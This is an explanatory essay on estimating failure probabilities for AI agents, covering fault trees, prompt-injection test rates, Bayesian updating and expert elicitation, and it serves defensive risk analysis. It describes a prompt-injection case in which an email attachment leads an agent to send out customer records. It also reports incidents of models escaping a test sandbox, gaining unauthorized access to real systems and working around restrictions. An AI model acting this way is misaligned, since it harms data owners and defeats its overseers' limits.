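# Rough failure probabilities in AI agent risk models, and whether they can rank security controls

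## What does a risk model of an AI agent contain, and what do its probabilities mean?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as email, a browser or a code shell, with limited human supervision. Someone gives it a task in ordinary language. The model picks a step, a tool carries it out, and the result comes back as text, which the model uses to pick the next step. A risk model of an agent estimates how probable an unwanted outcome is, such as a leak of confidential data. The analyst breaks the outcome down into the smaller failures that would have to happen first, assigns each a probability, and combines the probabilities by fixed rules of arithmetic. Analysts usually do this to decide which safeguards to pay for. Because agents are new and there are few records of their failures, most of the probabilities are guesses that could be wrong by a factor of three or ten.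 The method is useful only if its conclusions hold despite errors of that size.

Many of the failures start with what the agent reads. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that material so that the agent obeys them. This works because the user's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, with no firm boundary between instructions and data. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works through a case on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in which an imagined lone developer runs a booking service and lets the agent handle customer-support email. A malicious customer emails an attachment containing instructions in invisible characters. The agent opens the attachment, looks up other customers' records, and sends them out through a command-line tool, by email, or inside the web address of an image that the developer's chat program fetches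 automatically.

A control is a measure that makes a failure less likely or less harmful, such as human approval of outgoing messages. In the OpenClaw case, one candidate control was to run the agent's shell in a container with no network access. This closed the command-line route but left the other two open, and the rated risk did not change. Van hamme and colleagues also describe harm without an attacker, which a model covering only attacks would miss. In their example, an agent handling a routine request writes a database command without the condition that limits it to the right rows, and so corrupts customers' bookings.

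In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building traces the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. The paper criticises published estimates for AI because most only measure what a model is capable of. A capability score is an input to a risk model, but it leaves out who would attack, what they would target and what defences they would face.

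### Trees and gates

The most common way to write down the scenarios is a fault tree. Its top event is the unwanted outcome whose probability the analyst wants. Below that are the failures that would cause it, then the causes of those failures, and so on down to the basic events. The analyst assigns probabilities directly to the basic events and doesn't break them down further. Gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate occurs when all the gate's inputs occur, and the event above an OR gate occurs when at least one does. An attack tree has the same form, with an attacker's goal at the top.

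Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1962 to study how the launch control system of the US Minuteman missile might cause an accidental launch. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* reprints parts of that study and extends the method to a later version of the weapon. Nuclear engineers followed with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) describes as one of the first detailed quantitative risk analyses.

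The Bell engineers explained their idea with a domestic water heater. The tank bursts if the relief valve fails and the heating does not stop. The heating does not stop if the temperature sensor or controller fails, or the gas valve sticks open. So the tree has one AND gate with an OR gate beneath it, which makes it easy to see that the relief valve guards against all three other faults.

If the inputs are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not alter the probability of another, the gates have simple formulas:

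- AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The second formula subtracts the probability that none of the inputs occurs from one. Three independent failures of 10% each give 0.1% at an AND gate and 27.1% at an OR gate. Analysts often add the input probabilities at an OR gate, which here would give 30%. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes a similar shortcut as accurate to about 10% when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1. Assuming independence is more dangerous, because linked failures can make an AND gate far more likely to fire than the product of its input probabilities.

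The order of events can matter too. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) contains a toy tree in which an attacker must compromise the channel that carries prompts, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, before injecting instructions. For events that must happen in a set order, Boeing simply multiplied their individual probabilities and accepted that the result errs on the high side. An analyst can avoid this error by estimating the second event's probability on the assumption that the first has already happened. The product is then exact because, as Paté-Cornell sets out, the probability of two events together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

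Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that a fault tree covers only the causes of its own top event, and only those the analyst thinks realistic. Each event in the tree also either happens or does not, so a leak of one address counts the same as a leak of the whole customer database unless the analyst gives them separate trees.

### An office agent that may leak data

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a firm runs one agent that reads incoming email, opens internal files, and drafts and sends messages. The top event is that confidential data reaches at least one unauthorized outsider within a year, through the agent or its login credentials. An outbound filter checks the agent's messages before they leave, but it can't stop a thief who uses the credentials to read the files directly.

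| Basic event | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| I | Hostile text reaches the agent during the year | 0.5 |
| M | The agent obeys the hostile text, given that it arrives | 0.1 |
| E | The agent addresses confidential material to the wrong person by its own error during the year | 0.2 |
| F | The outbound filter fails to stop the message | 0.3 |
| K | Someone steals the agent's credentials during the year | 0.05 |
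| D | The theft goes unnoticed long enough for data to leave | 0.4 |

All six figures are inventions and describe no real product. With independent events, the calculation runs from the bottom of the tree to the top:

1. Hostile text arrives and the agent obeys it (AND): 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
2. Either that happens or the agent makes its own addressing error (OR): 1 − (0.95 × 0.8) = 0.24.
3. The filter also fails (AND): 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072.
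4. Someone steals the credentials and nobody notices (AND): 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02.
5. Data leaks by email or through the stolen credentials (OR): 1 − (0.928 × 0.98) = 0.0906, or about 9.1%.

The same tree can be read as a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. The three sets are hostile text, obedience and a filter failure (1.5%); an addressing error and a filter failure (6%); and a theft of credentials and a failure to notice it (2%). These probabilities add up to 9.5%, slightly more than the exact answer, because a year in which several routes lead to a leak is counted more than once. Even without the probabilities, the list shows that no basic event can cause a leak alone, because every set has more than one member.

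### Per attempt, per task, per year

In the table, the figure of 0.1 for M means that the agent obeys at least one hostile email in one out of every ten years in which such email arrives. If an analyst took the figure from a test that counted single emails, it would instead mean that the agent obeys one hostile email in ten. Suppose any year with hostile email brings fifty of them, and the agent obeys each independently with probability 0.1. The chance that it obeys at least one that year is then 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Using that value for M raises the probability of the top event from 9.1% to about 20%, solely because 0.1 is measured per email instead of per year.

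If a failure has probability q on each of n independent occasions, the probability that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For failures that arrive at a steady rate λ over a time t, Stamatelatos and colleagues give the equivalent formula 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is below 0.1.

The conversion also works in reverse, which helps check a guess. If the office agent sends 10,000 messages a year, an E of 0.2 corresponds to about one misaddressed confidential message in every 45,000 sent. Someone who finds that rate implausibly low or high has a reason to revise E. If ten firms each ran such an agent with the same traffic, the chance that at least one agent would make the error within the year would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

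Boeing's missile engineers required every probability entering a gate to be on the same basis, "per test" or "per launch", and the result then has the same basis. A rate can also be combined with a probability at an AND gate. If ten dangerous messages a year reach a filter that misses 30% of them, three a year get through. In the office example, I, E and K are probabilities for a year, while M, F and D are probabilities on demand, which apply only when a safeguard is called on. The arithmetic treats each safeguard as holding or failing once for the whole year, which is tolerable when dangerous messages are rare but badly wrong when there are dozens a year.

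A probability needs more than a unit of exposure, because it also depends on the deployment. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, gives the example of an engine, which fails more often at full power than at idle, so its failure rate depends on how the crew flies. An agent that reads only internal documents and one that answers a public support address may run on the same language model, but anyone in the world can send text to the second. The 0.5 for hostile text describes one office's inbox and would have to be reassessed for another's.

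A failure probability also depends on how failure is defined. The Bell study counted any ignition of the missile's first stage as an inadvertent launch, including an explosion inside a closed silo. The definition in Boeing's later plan also requires the silo cover to be open. An explosion under a closed cover therefore counts toward only the first probability, although both are called the probability of inadvertent launch. For the office agent, someone has to decide whether a confidential file sent to the wrong colleague inside the firm counts as a leak (here it does not), and whether an encrypted file that the recipient cannot open does. Two teams that answer these questions differently can report very different probabilities for the same agent, even if they agree on how it behaves.

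*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the total annual probability of at least one successful incident and its expected impact. The office example also uses a yearly probability but leaves out impact. The probability of at least one incident is convenient, but it doesn't distinguish a year with one leak from a year with twenty.

### Chance and ignorance

Even if everyone agrees on the unit, the deployment and the definition, the firm will either have a leak this year or not, and the 9.1% reflects two kinds of uncertainty about which will happen. Paté-Cornell illustrates them with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of one in six, but nobody can predict which will come up. This is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are in doubt. This is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. Throwing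 the die many times reduces the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory uncertainty.

The difference is easy to miss because a single number can represent both. Suppose two analysts each put M at 0.1. One has good evidence that the true value is 0.1. The other thinks it is either 0.01 or 0.19, with equal probability, and reports the average. For one office in one year, they would accept the same bet. But if a hundred offices use the same agent and all receive hostile text, the first analyst expects the agent to obey in about ten of them, while the second expects either about one or about nineteen. The second analyst also has much more to gain from a test.

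For AI agents, most of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, according to Touzet and colleagues. There is little historical data, outsiders often have no access to the systems, and developers fit a model's internal workings to data instead of designing them part by part, so there is no blueprint to derive a failure rate from. The probabilities in an agent's risk model are therefore mostly what Paté-Cornell calls Bayesian, meaning that they express beliefs based on all the available information, including expert judgement. They are legitimate, but they change when the information changes, even if the agent stays the same.

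The Bell engineers suggested interpreting a small probability by asking how much exposure would produce one expected event. A yearly probability of 9.1% corresponds to about one expected leak in eleven agent-years, which could be eleven similar offices for one year or one office for eleven years under unchanged conditions. A leak is still not certain by the eleventh year, and if the years are independent, the chance of at least one in that time is about 65%.

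### Two uses for the same tree

The engineers who produced the first fault-tree figures, in the Bell study, warned that their probabilities were "not sacred" and not necessarily accurate to the two digits printed, but considered them useful for locating critical areas. This warning separates two uses that Stamatelatos and colleagues list for fault trees. An organisation can compare the probability of the top event with a limit to judge whether the risk is acceptable, or it can rank the contributors to decide where to spend first.

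The first use requires an accurate estimate of the probability and a limit to compare it with, which has to come from outside the tree. Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which regulators compare developers' results with risk tolerances that society has fixed beforehand, and Paté-Cornell insists on keeping the decision-maker's preferences out of the estimate. If the firm with the office agent tolerates a 10% chance of a leak per year, the agent passes at 9.1%. But the filter's failure probability, F, is a guess. If the true value is 0.1, the chance of a leak falls to 4.4%. If it is 0.9, three times the guess, the chance rises to 23% and the agent fails.

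Ranking controls only requires knowing which one prevents more leaks and roughly how many more, and some errors in the estimates cancel when controls are compared. Suppose one control halves addressing errors and another halves obedience to hostile text. In both cases, a message must still pass the filter to leak, so the benefit of each control is multiplied by F, the probability that it passes. The first control therefore prevents more leaks than the second whether F is 0.1 or 0.9.

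This helps more when the contributors differ widely in size. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10% to 20% of basic events matter much to the top event, and that contributors tend to fall into groups whose importance differs by orders of magnitude. With gaps that large, an error of a factor of three would change the order little. The office agent's three routes are closer together, at 6%, 2% and 1.5%, so their order is less secure. The filter also doesn't affect stolen credentials, so an error in F does not cancel when the firm compares that route with the others. At F = 0.1, addressing errors and stolen credentials each contribute 2%, and equally effective controls on the two would tie.

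## What can test results and incident records say about how often agents fail?

Published data can inform M, the chance that the agent obeys hostile text, better than it can the other five invented probabilities in the office example. Developers now test their models against prompt injection before release and publish an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that work. Some calculate this rate per attempt and others per scenario, which is one staged task with an attack planted in it. The two rates can differ widely in the same test.

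### One model, many rates

Several developers report results on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built with model developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan held public competitions in which people attacked leading models, then kept the attacks that tended to work on more than one model. An attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data, destroying files or making a payment. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives results for 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15.

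By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. Most of the successes came when the agent operated a computer through its screen (4.1% within 15 attempts, against 0.3% for coding). Among other developers' models, the lowest rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%, although Gray Swan tested those models through their public services, whose safeguards may differ.

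The 0.1% figure comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, in one of the larger tests any developer has published. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.02% to 0.16%, a sevenfold range from sampling error alone.

Changes in the test itself matter much more. These are Anthropic's results for one model, Opus 5, reasoning at length before it acts:

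| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Single attempts that succeed | Success within all attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, July | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) |
| Enlarged benchmark, September | 0.4% | 4.8% (15 attempts) |
| Coding, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios (200 attempts each) |
| Coding, September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 scenarios (200 attempts each) |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September | 90.93% | 40 of 40 scenarios (200 attempts each) |
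| Browser, July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios (10 attempts each) |
| Browser with full safeguards, July | 0% | 0 of 129 scenarios (10 attempts each) |

The coding tests use Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade's measured success rate rose almost fivefold between July and September. The most likely reason is a change in which model answered the requests. In September, an older and weaker model answered whenever a screen for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests blocked Opus 5, and this older model answered 57% of the valid requests in the test. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate reached 91%. Anthropic treats that result as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well.

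An analyst looking for a single rate for Opus 5 could therefore pick a figure anywhere from 0.2% to 91%, even before considering safeguards. Rankings of models can also depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's own tests of its three GPT-5.6 models found average attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, so Luna resisted best. Anthropic reports the reverse order on the Gray Swan benchmark in July, with attack success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

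In the coding tests, the effect of a control varied less than the failure rate without it. Anthropic's injection probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, cut the failure rate for Opus 5 about threefold in the July test, sevenfold in the September test and fivefold against the stronger attacker, while the rate without them varied by a factor of 160. This is encouraging for ranking controls, but it does not hold for every model or task. Against the stronger attacker, the probes lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 only from 19.5% to 15.8%, and they made no difference for Fable 5.1 operating a computer through its screen.

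### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can send one message can usually send many. If each attempt in the July coding test had an independent 0.56% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0056)²⁰⁰, or 67%. Attackers would then have succeeded at least once in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they did so in only 13, or 33%.

About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, all in those 13 scenarios, where the average success rate was 1.7%. None of the 5,400 attempts in the other 27 scenarios succeeded. Failures were even more concentrated in a test of 14 computer-use scenarios, where Opus 5 failed about 15 times in 2,800 attempts, every time in the same scenario. If each scenario had been equally likely to produce a failure, about nine of them would have had at least one.

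Clustering makes sense because each scenario fixes the task, the tools and where the attacker's text appears. Some combinations have a weakness that attackers can exploit repeatedly, while others seem to have none, so the average rate may be accurate for very few of them.

The independence formula is tolerable for a few attempts but poor for many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an earlier model, against which one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

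When success rates differ between scenarios, applying the formula to the average rate overstates the chance that an attacker will break a randomly chosen scenario. Extra attempts add almost nothing in a weak scenario that the attacker is already nearly sure to break, and they achieve nothing in a strong one. But this estimate is far too low for a firm whose agent resembles a weak scenario. At 1.7% per attempt, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

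### What zero failures proves

With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but zero successes in 129 scenarios supports a weaker claim.

Suppose the true chance of failure per scenario is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent scenarios is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time. For large n, that p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 129 scenarios it gives 2.3%, so a test with no failures rules out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about one scenario in 43, but it is consistent with any lower rate, whether one in 50 or one in a million.

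Anthropic's attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, or 1,290 attempts in all, which would give an upper bound of only 3/1,290, or 0.23%. That smaller bound would be justified if attempts were independent, but successes cluster strongly, so ten failed attacks on one scenario provide much less evidence than one failed attack on each of ten scenarios. The sample size for estimating whether a new task will be weak is therefore the number of scenarios, 129.

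With the same safeguards, the previous model, Opus 4.8, failed in one of the 129 scenarios, and the newer model failed in none. One failure is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%, so this difference is no evidence that the newer model is safer in this setting. It is clearly safer with the safeguards off, where it failed in 11 scenarios, compared with 81 for Opus 4.8. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.2% would require about 1,500 scenarios without a failure.

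All this assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of the tasks the agent will face. Anthropic's staff chose them, and no formula corrects for a kind of attack they left out. OpenAI gives a similar warning about the alignment results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Updating a guess with a test

The rule of three gives an upper bound, but a fault tree needs a best estimate as well. Bayesian updating supplies one by combining a test with what the analyst believed beforehand. The usual tool for a probability is the beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. They behave like counts from an imaginary earlier test with a failures and b non-failures, and the mean of the curve is a/(a + b). After a real test with s failures in n trials, the analyst adds the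 real counts to the imaginary ones:

- Before the test: beta(a, b), with mean a/(a + b)
- After the test: beta(a + s, b + n − s), with mean (a + s)/(a + b + n)

An analyst with no opinion might start from beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After 0 failures in 129 scenarios, the curve becomes beta(1, 130). Its mean is 0.76%, and there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 2.3%, about the same limit as the rule of three gives. Another common starting point, beta(0.5, 0.5), gives a mean of 0.38%. So two analysts with no opinion can reach average estimates that differ by a factor of two after the same clean test. The starting point matters less once there are failures to count. With the safeguards off, Fable 5.1 failed in 10 of 110 browser scenarios, and the two analysts would estimate its failure rate at 9.8% and 9.5%.

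The method can also discount a test that only partly resembles real use. An analyst who thinks a staged browser scenario is worth a tenth of a real one can enter 12.9 clean trials instead of 129. Starting from beta(1, 1), the mean is then 6.7% and the 95% bound is about 19%. This mean is almost nine times what it would be with all 129 trials counted, and the increase comes entirely from the analyst's guess of a tenth.

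For the office agent, suppose the firm starts with M at 0.1 and gives that guess the weight of ten observations, which gives a beta(1, 9) curve. It then builds a copy of the office and simulates twenty hostile years, each with a different set of attacking emails. If the agent never obeys the emails, the curve becomes beta(1, 29) and M falls to 3.3%. The chance of a leak falls only from 9.1% to 8.3%, because most of the risk comes from the agent's addressing errors. The invented firm has run no such test, so its M stays at 0.1.

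### From a test rate to a year in one office

Without its own test, the firm has to work from published rates. M covers a whole year in which hostile text arrives, so the firm must first convert the rate per attempt:

M = 1 − (1 − r × s)ᴺ

where r is the success rate per attempt in the test, N is the number of hostile messages the agent reads in such a year, and s corrects for differences between the test and real use. With r at 0.2%, the July benchmark figure for Opus 5, N at 50 and s at 1, the formula gives 9.5%, close to the 0.1 in the table of basic events.

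Only r comes from data. N is a guess, and M is very sensitive to it. Five hostile messages would give 1%, and five hundred would give 63%. A firm could narrow the range for N by scanning its own incoming mail for hidden instructions, but a short search wouldn't narrow it much. The rule of three applies to time as well as to trials, so if hostile messages arrive at a steady rate, three months without one only rules out a rate above about twelve a year. They probably don't arrive steadily. The office example assumes that half of all years bring none and the others bring fifty, as might happen if attackers work in campaigns. In that case, a quiet quarter is even weaker evidence about the next one.

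The correction s could be above or below 1. Several features of the tests make them harsher than ordinary use:

- Gray Swan kept attacks that had already worked on several models, so a typical hostile email is probably weaker.
- In the browser tests, Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always encounters the attack, whereas a real agent may never open the message.
- A test counts any harmful action, and only some of those would leak data.
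- In the coding tests the attacker trains on the very scenarios that it will attack. Anthropic calls this threat model "deliberately permissive", since real attackers rarely know the target system and risk detection with every attempt.

On the other hand, a fixed set of old attacks doesn't measure how well new methods work, and a determined attacker may study one firm and adapt. The office may also have tools that no benchmark includes. With N still at 50, M would be 3.3% if s were a third and 26% if s were three. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's rates measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

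Clustering complicates the conversion further. The 0.2% average could come from one office in ten where 2% of attempts succeed and nine where none do. The average M across the ten offices would then be 6.4%, but the weak office would have an M of 64% and the others an M of zero. A firm would learn a lot by testing its own system and very little from a better estimate of the average. If its office were the weak one, 200 test emails would have a 98% chance of producing at least one success.

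The type of task also affects how often attacks succeed. According to VentureBeat, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the agent operated a computer through its screen. An analyst who used the coding figure for an agent that clicks through web pages would have badly underestimated the risk.

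Published rates also go out of date within the year the estimate is supposed to cover. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the company published. A firm that upgrades its agent automatically will have several values of r in one year. A safeguard that hands requests to an older model can raise the rate again, as the September coding tests showed.

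### Incidents, monitoring and surveys

Records of real failures avoid the problem of staged scenarios, but they are hard to turn into rates. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

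The known number of such intrusions by Claude went from zero to three because another company's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. The number of public incidents therefore depends on how hard people search and how willing they are to publish, as well as on how often agents fail. To get a rate, an analyst must also divide the three intrusions by the number of test runs that could have gone wrong in this way. That rate would describe models doing hacking exercises, which has little bearing on an agent that answers email. For the office agent, an incident collection is most useful for checking the tree's structure, because an analyst can see whether the basic events cover each case.

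Monitoring lets a developer estimate a failure rate, because the developer knows how much traffic it watched. Anthropic screens internal use of its models and found that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). At a rate of 0.01%, one event is expected in 10,000 completions, and the chance of at least one is 63%. The office agent's guessed rate of one misaddressed message in 45,000 is about 0.002%. Even if Anthropic had been counting misaddressed messages, its upper limit would be too high to show whether that guess is reasonable.

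The count covers cases in which the model evaded a safety screen or permission check to finish a user's task. The traffic came from Anthropic's staff and test runs, and the count includes only what the monitoring caught. If a monitor catches one event in four, the true rate is four times the reported one, but the developer can't learn from the monitor what fraction it catches. Outside testing gives some reason to doubt that the count is complete. One of Anthropic's partners noticed Fable 5.1 reading files outside its permitted environment, then investigated and found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same weakness.

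Surveys of companies seem to count failures in ordinary business use, which the other sources do not, but their headline numbers are difficult to use in a fault tree. In an invented example, a security vendor writes to 5,000 firms, 500 reply, and 300 of those report "an AI agent security incident" in the past year, so the headline figure is 60%. If firms that had suffered an incident were much more likely to reply, the share among all 5,000 could be as low as 6%. If the 60% is right, the yearly rate per agent is about 4.5% if each firm runs 20 similar agents, and about 0.5% if each runs 200. The word "incident" might also cover anything from a blocked attack to a stolen database. Together these uncertainties exceed a factor of a hundred, and a larger sample would not reduce them.

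Most of the organizations that publish figures also have a stake in them. Firms that sell protection for agents benefit from alarming numbers, while developers benefit from low ones, or at least lower ones than their rivals. It therefore matters who chose the attacks and which safeguards were on, but the figures can still be useful. Anthropic published the 91% success rate against its own model, and that result deserves more trust than a flattering one would because it reflects badly on the company.

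The most plentiful public evidence, from hundreds of thousands of staged attacks, would make the estimate of M more precise, but hostile text is the smallest of the three routes to a leak, at 1.5%. The largest, at 6%, depends on the agent's addressing errors and on the filter, and attack tests measure neither. The firm could measure F by sending dummy records through its filter. It could also look for addressing errors in a sample of old messages, but with E put at one in 45,000, finding none in several thousand messages would leave E almost as uncertain as before. The firm therefore has to rely on expert judgement for E and for how often attacks arrive.

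## How can expert judgement be turned into a usable probability?

To estimate E, the yearly chance of an addressing error, the office firm has to ask staff who know the agent. Most of them would probably call such an error "unlikely", but a fault tree needs a number, and people use the same word for very different probabilities.

Even specialists who use these words at work disagree about what they mean. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 19 professional forecasters in Scotland how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if "triggering is likely". The answers ranged from 8 to 64, and ten of the 19 said 50 or fewer.

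The gap can be far larger for words that describe the small probabilities common in risk models. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands medical risks. The average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies. European Commission guidelines for drug labels reserve the word for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, so a patient who takes it to mean 10% overestimates the risk by a factor of at least 100.

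Several organisations publish tables that give a probability range for words such as "likely", but the ranges differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% to the UN's climate panel and 60–90% to NATO. Readers also tend not to look the words up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range the writers had in mind. With words alone, people's ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. A link to the official table raised the overlap only to 39%, because fewer than half the readers clicked on it. Printing the range in brackets after the word raised it to 66%. "Unlikely" caused the most trouble of the four phrases tested. Rating bands such as "low" and "high" have the same weakness unless numbers define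 them.

### Building a range for E

The estimator should first define the event so precisely that two people with complete records would agree on whether it had happened. E might be the event that, between 1 January and 31 December, the agent addresses at least one message containing customer or staff records to an outsider who has no right to see them. The error counts even if the filter then stops the message, because the filter has its own probability, F. I and M cover errors caused by hostile text, so E leaves them out.

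The next step is to find a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses historical frequencies and case studies before considering what AI changes. A test result can serve as the starting point for M. For E, the nearest comparison is the people who used to send the firm's messages. Suppose the firm's records show that they misaddressed six confidential messages out of 300,000 sent, or one in 50,000. At that rate, an agent sending 10,000 messages a year would have an 18% chance of making at least one such error.

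The estimator then chooses an order of magnitude. If the agent made errors a tenth as often as the staff, E would be about 2%, and if it made them ten times as often, E would be 86%. The agent doesn't get tired, which is a reason to go lower. But it may not notice that a name looks wrong, and the staff records omit errors that nobody caught, which are reasons to go higher. Without a strong reason to change the error rate by a factor of ten, the estimator stays near 18%.

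Now the estimator gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. Asking for the ends of the range first helps, because people who start with a best guess tend to set the ends too close to it. Suppose the range for E is 0.08 to 0.33, with 70% confidence. Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level, here 90%.

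One way to convert a 70% range into a 90% range is to assume that the logarithm of the uncertain value follows a bell curve. On that curve, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the middle and a 70% range extends 1.036, so the range must become 1.645/1.036, or 1.59, times as wide on the logarithmic scale. The ratio of the high end to the low end then rises from about 4.1 to 4.1^1.59, or roughly 9.5, which gives a 90% range for E of about 0.05 to 0.5.

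Estimators also need to define "best guess", which could mean the most likely value, the median or the mean. On this curve, those are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.20. The table of basic events uses the mean, because when an event's probability is uncertain, its overall chance is the average of the possible probabilities. An estimator who reports the most likely value without saying so would halve E.

Finally, the estimator tests the range by comparing two imaginary bets. One pays a prize if the true value lies inside the range, and the other pays the same prize for drawing a white ball from a bag with nine white balls and one red. An estimator who prefers the bag has less than 90% confidence in the range and should widen it, while one who prefers to bet on the range should narrow it.

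Comparing the ends of the range with known cases also helps. An E of 0.05 means one misaddressed confidential message in about 195,000, a quarter of the staff's error rate. An E of 0.5 means one in about 14,000, or three and a half times their rate. If the firm knew of a similar agent that did much worse, the range would be too narrow.

A reviewer can catch mistakes that the estimator misses, if the reviewer is really checking. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test of this in which SaferAI sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with supporting reasons, three of which it had falsified. He objected to all three. A trial with one person is weak evidence about other reviewers, but any firm can repeat it cheaply.

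### How often the truth falls outside

An estimator is well calibrated if about 90% of their 90% ranges contain the truth, and if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Estimators usually err by being overconfident and giving ranges that are too narrow. In 1988 the psychologists Brun and Teigen asked medical doctors for ranges that would contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations of probability phrases. Averaged over 14 phrases, the ranges contained less than 65%.

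If the person who gave 0.05 to 0.5 for E were overconfident to that degree, the range would need to be about 1.76 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. Applying this adjustment to the yearly rate of errors, which keeps the probability from exceeding one, gives a range of about 0.02 to 0.85 for E. The upper end is then about forty times the lower end, rather than ten times.

Experience in a field does not by itself make people good at estimating frequencies. Ebert and colleagues also asked the avalanche forecasters how often a person crossing a large steep slope would trigger an avalanche when the official danger level was "considerable". The median answer was 50 times in 100. According to an earlier analysis they cite, a reasonable upper limit was about 1 in 100. The survey accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, which made low answers harder to give, but most answers were far above the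 bottom of the scale.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. Members of the public in the same survey gave lower estimates when asked for the number of avalanches per 100 slopes than when asked for a percentage chance. An analyst can therefore ask for E both as a yearly percentage and as errors per 100,000 messages. If the two answers don't match after conversion, the estimator has to reconsider them.

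### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's weights

Asking several experts lets some of their errors cancel, and their disagreement roughly indicates how uncertain the quantity is. The oldest formal procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts first estimate alone and write down their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. A three-round study usually takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). At the extreme, a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants, published in 1990, drew on several hundred experts over several years.

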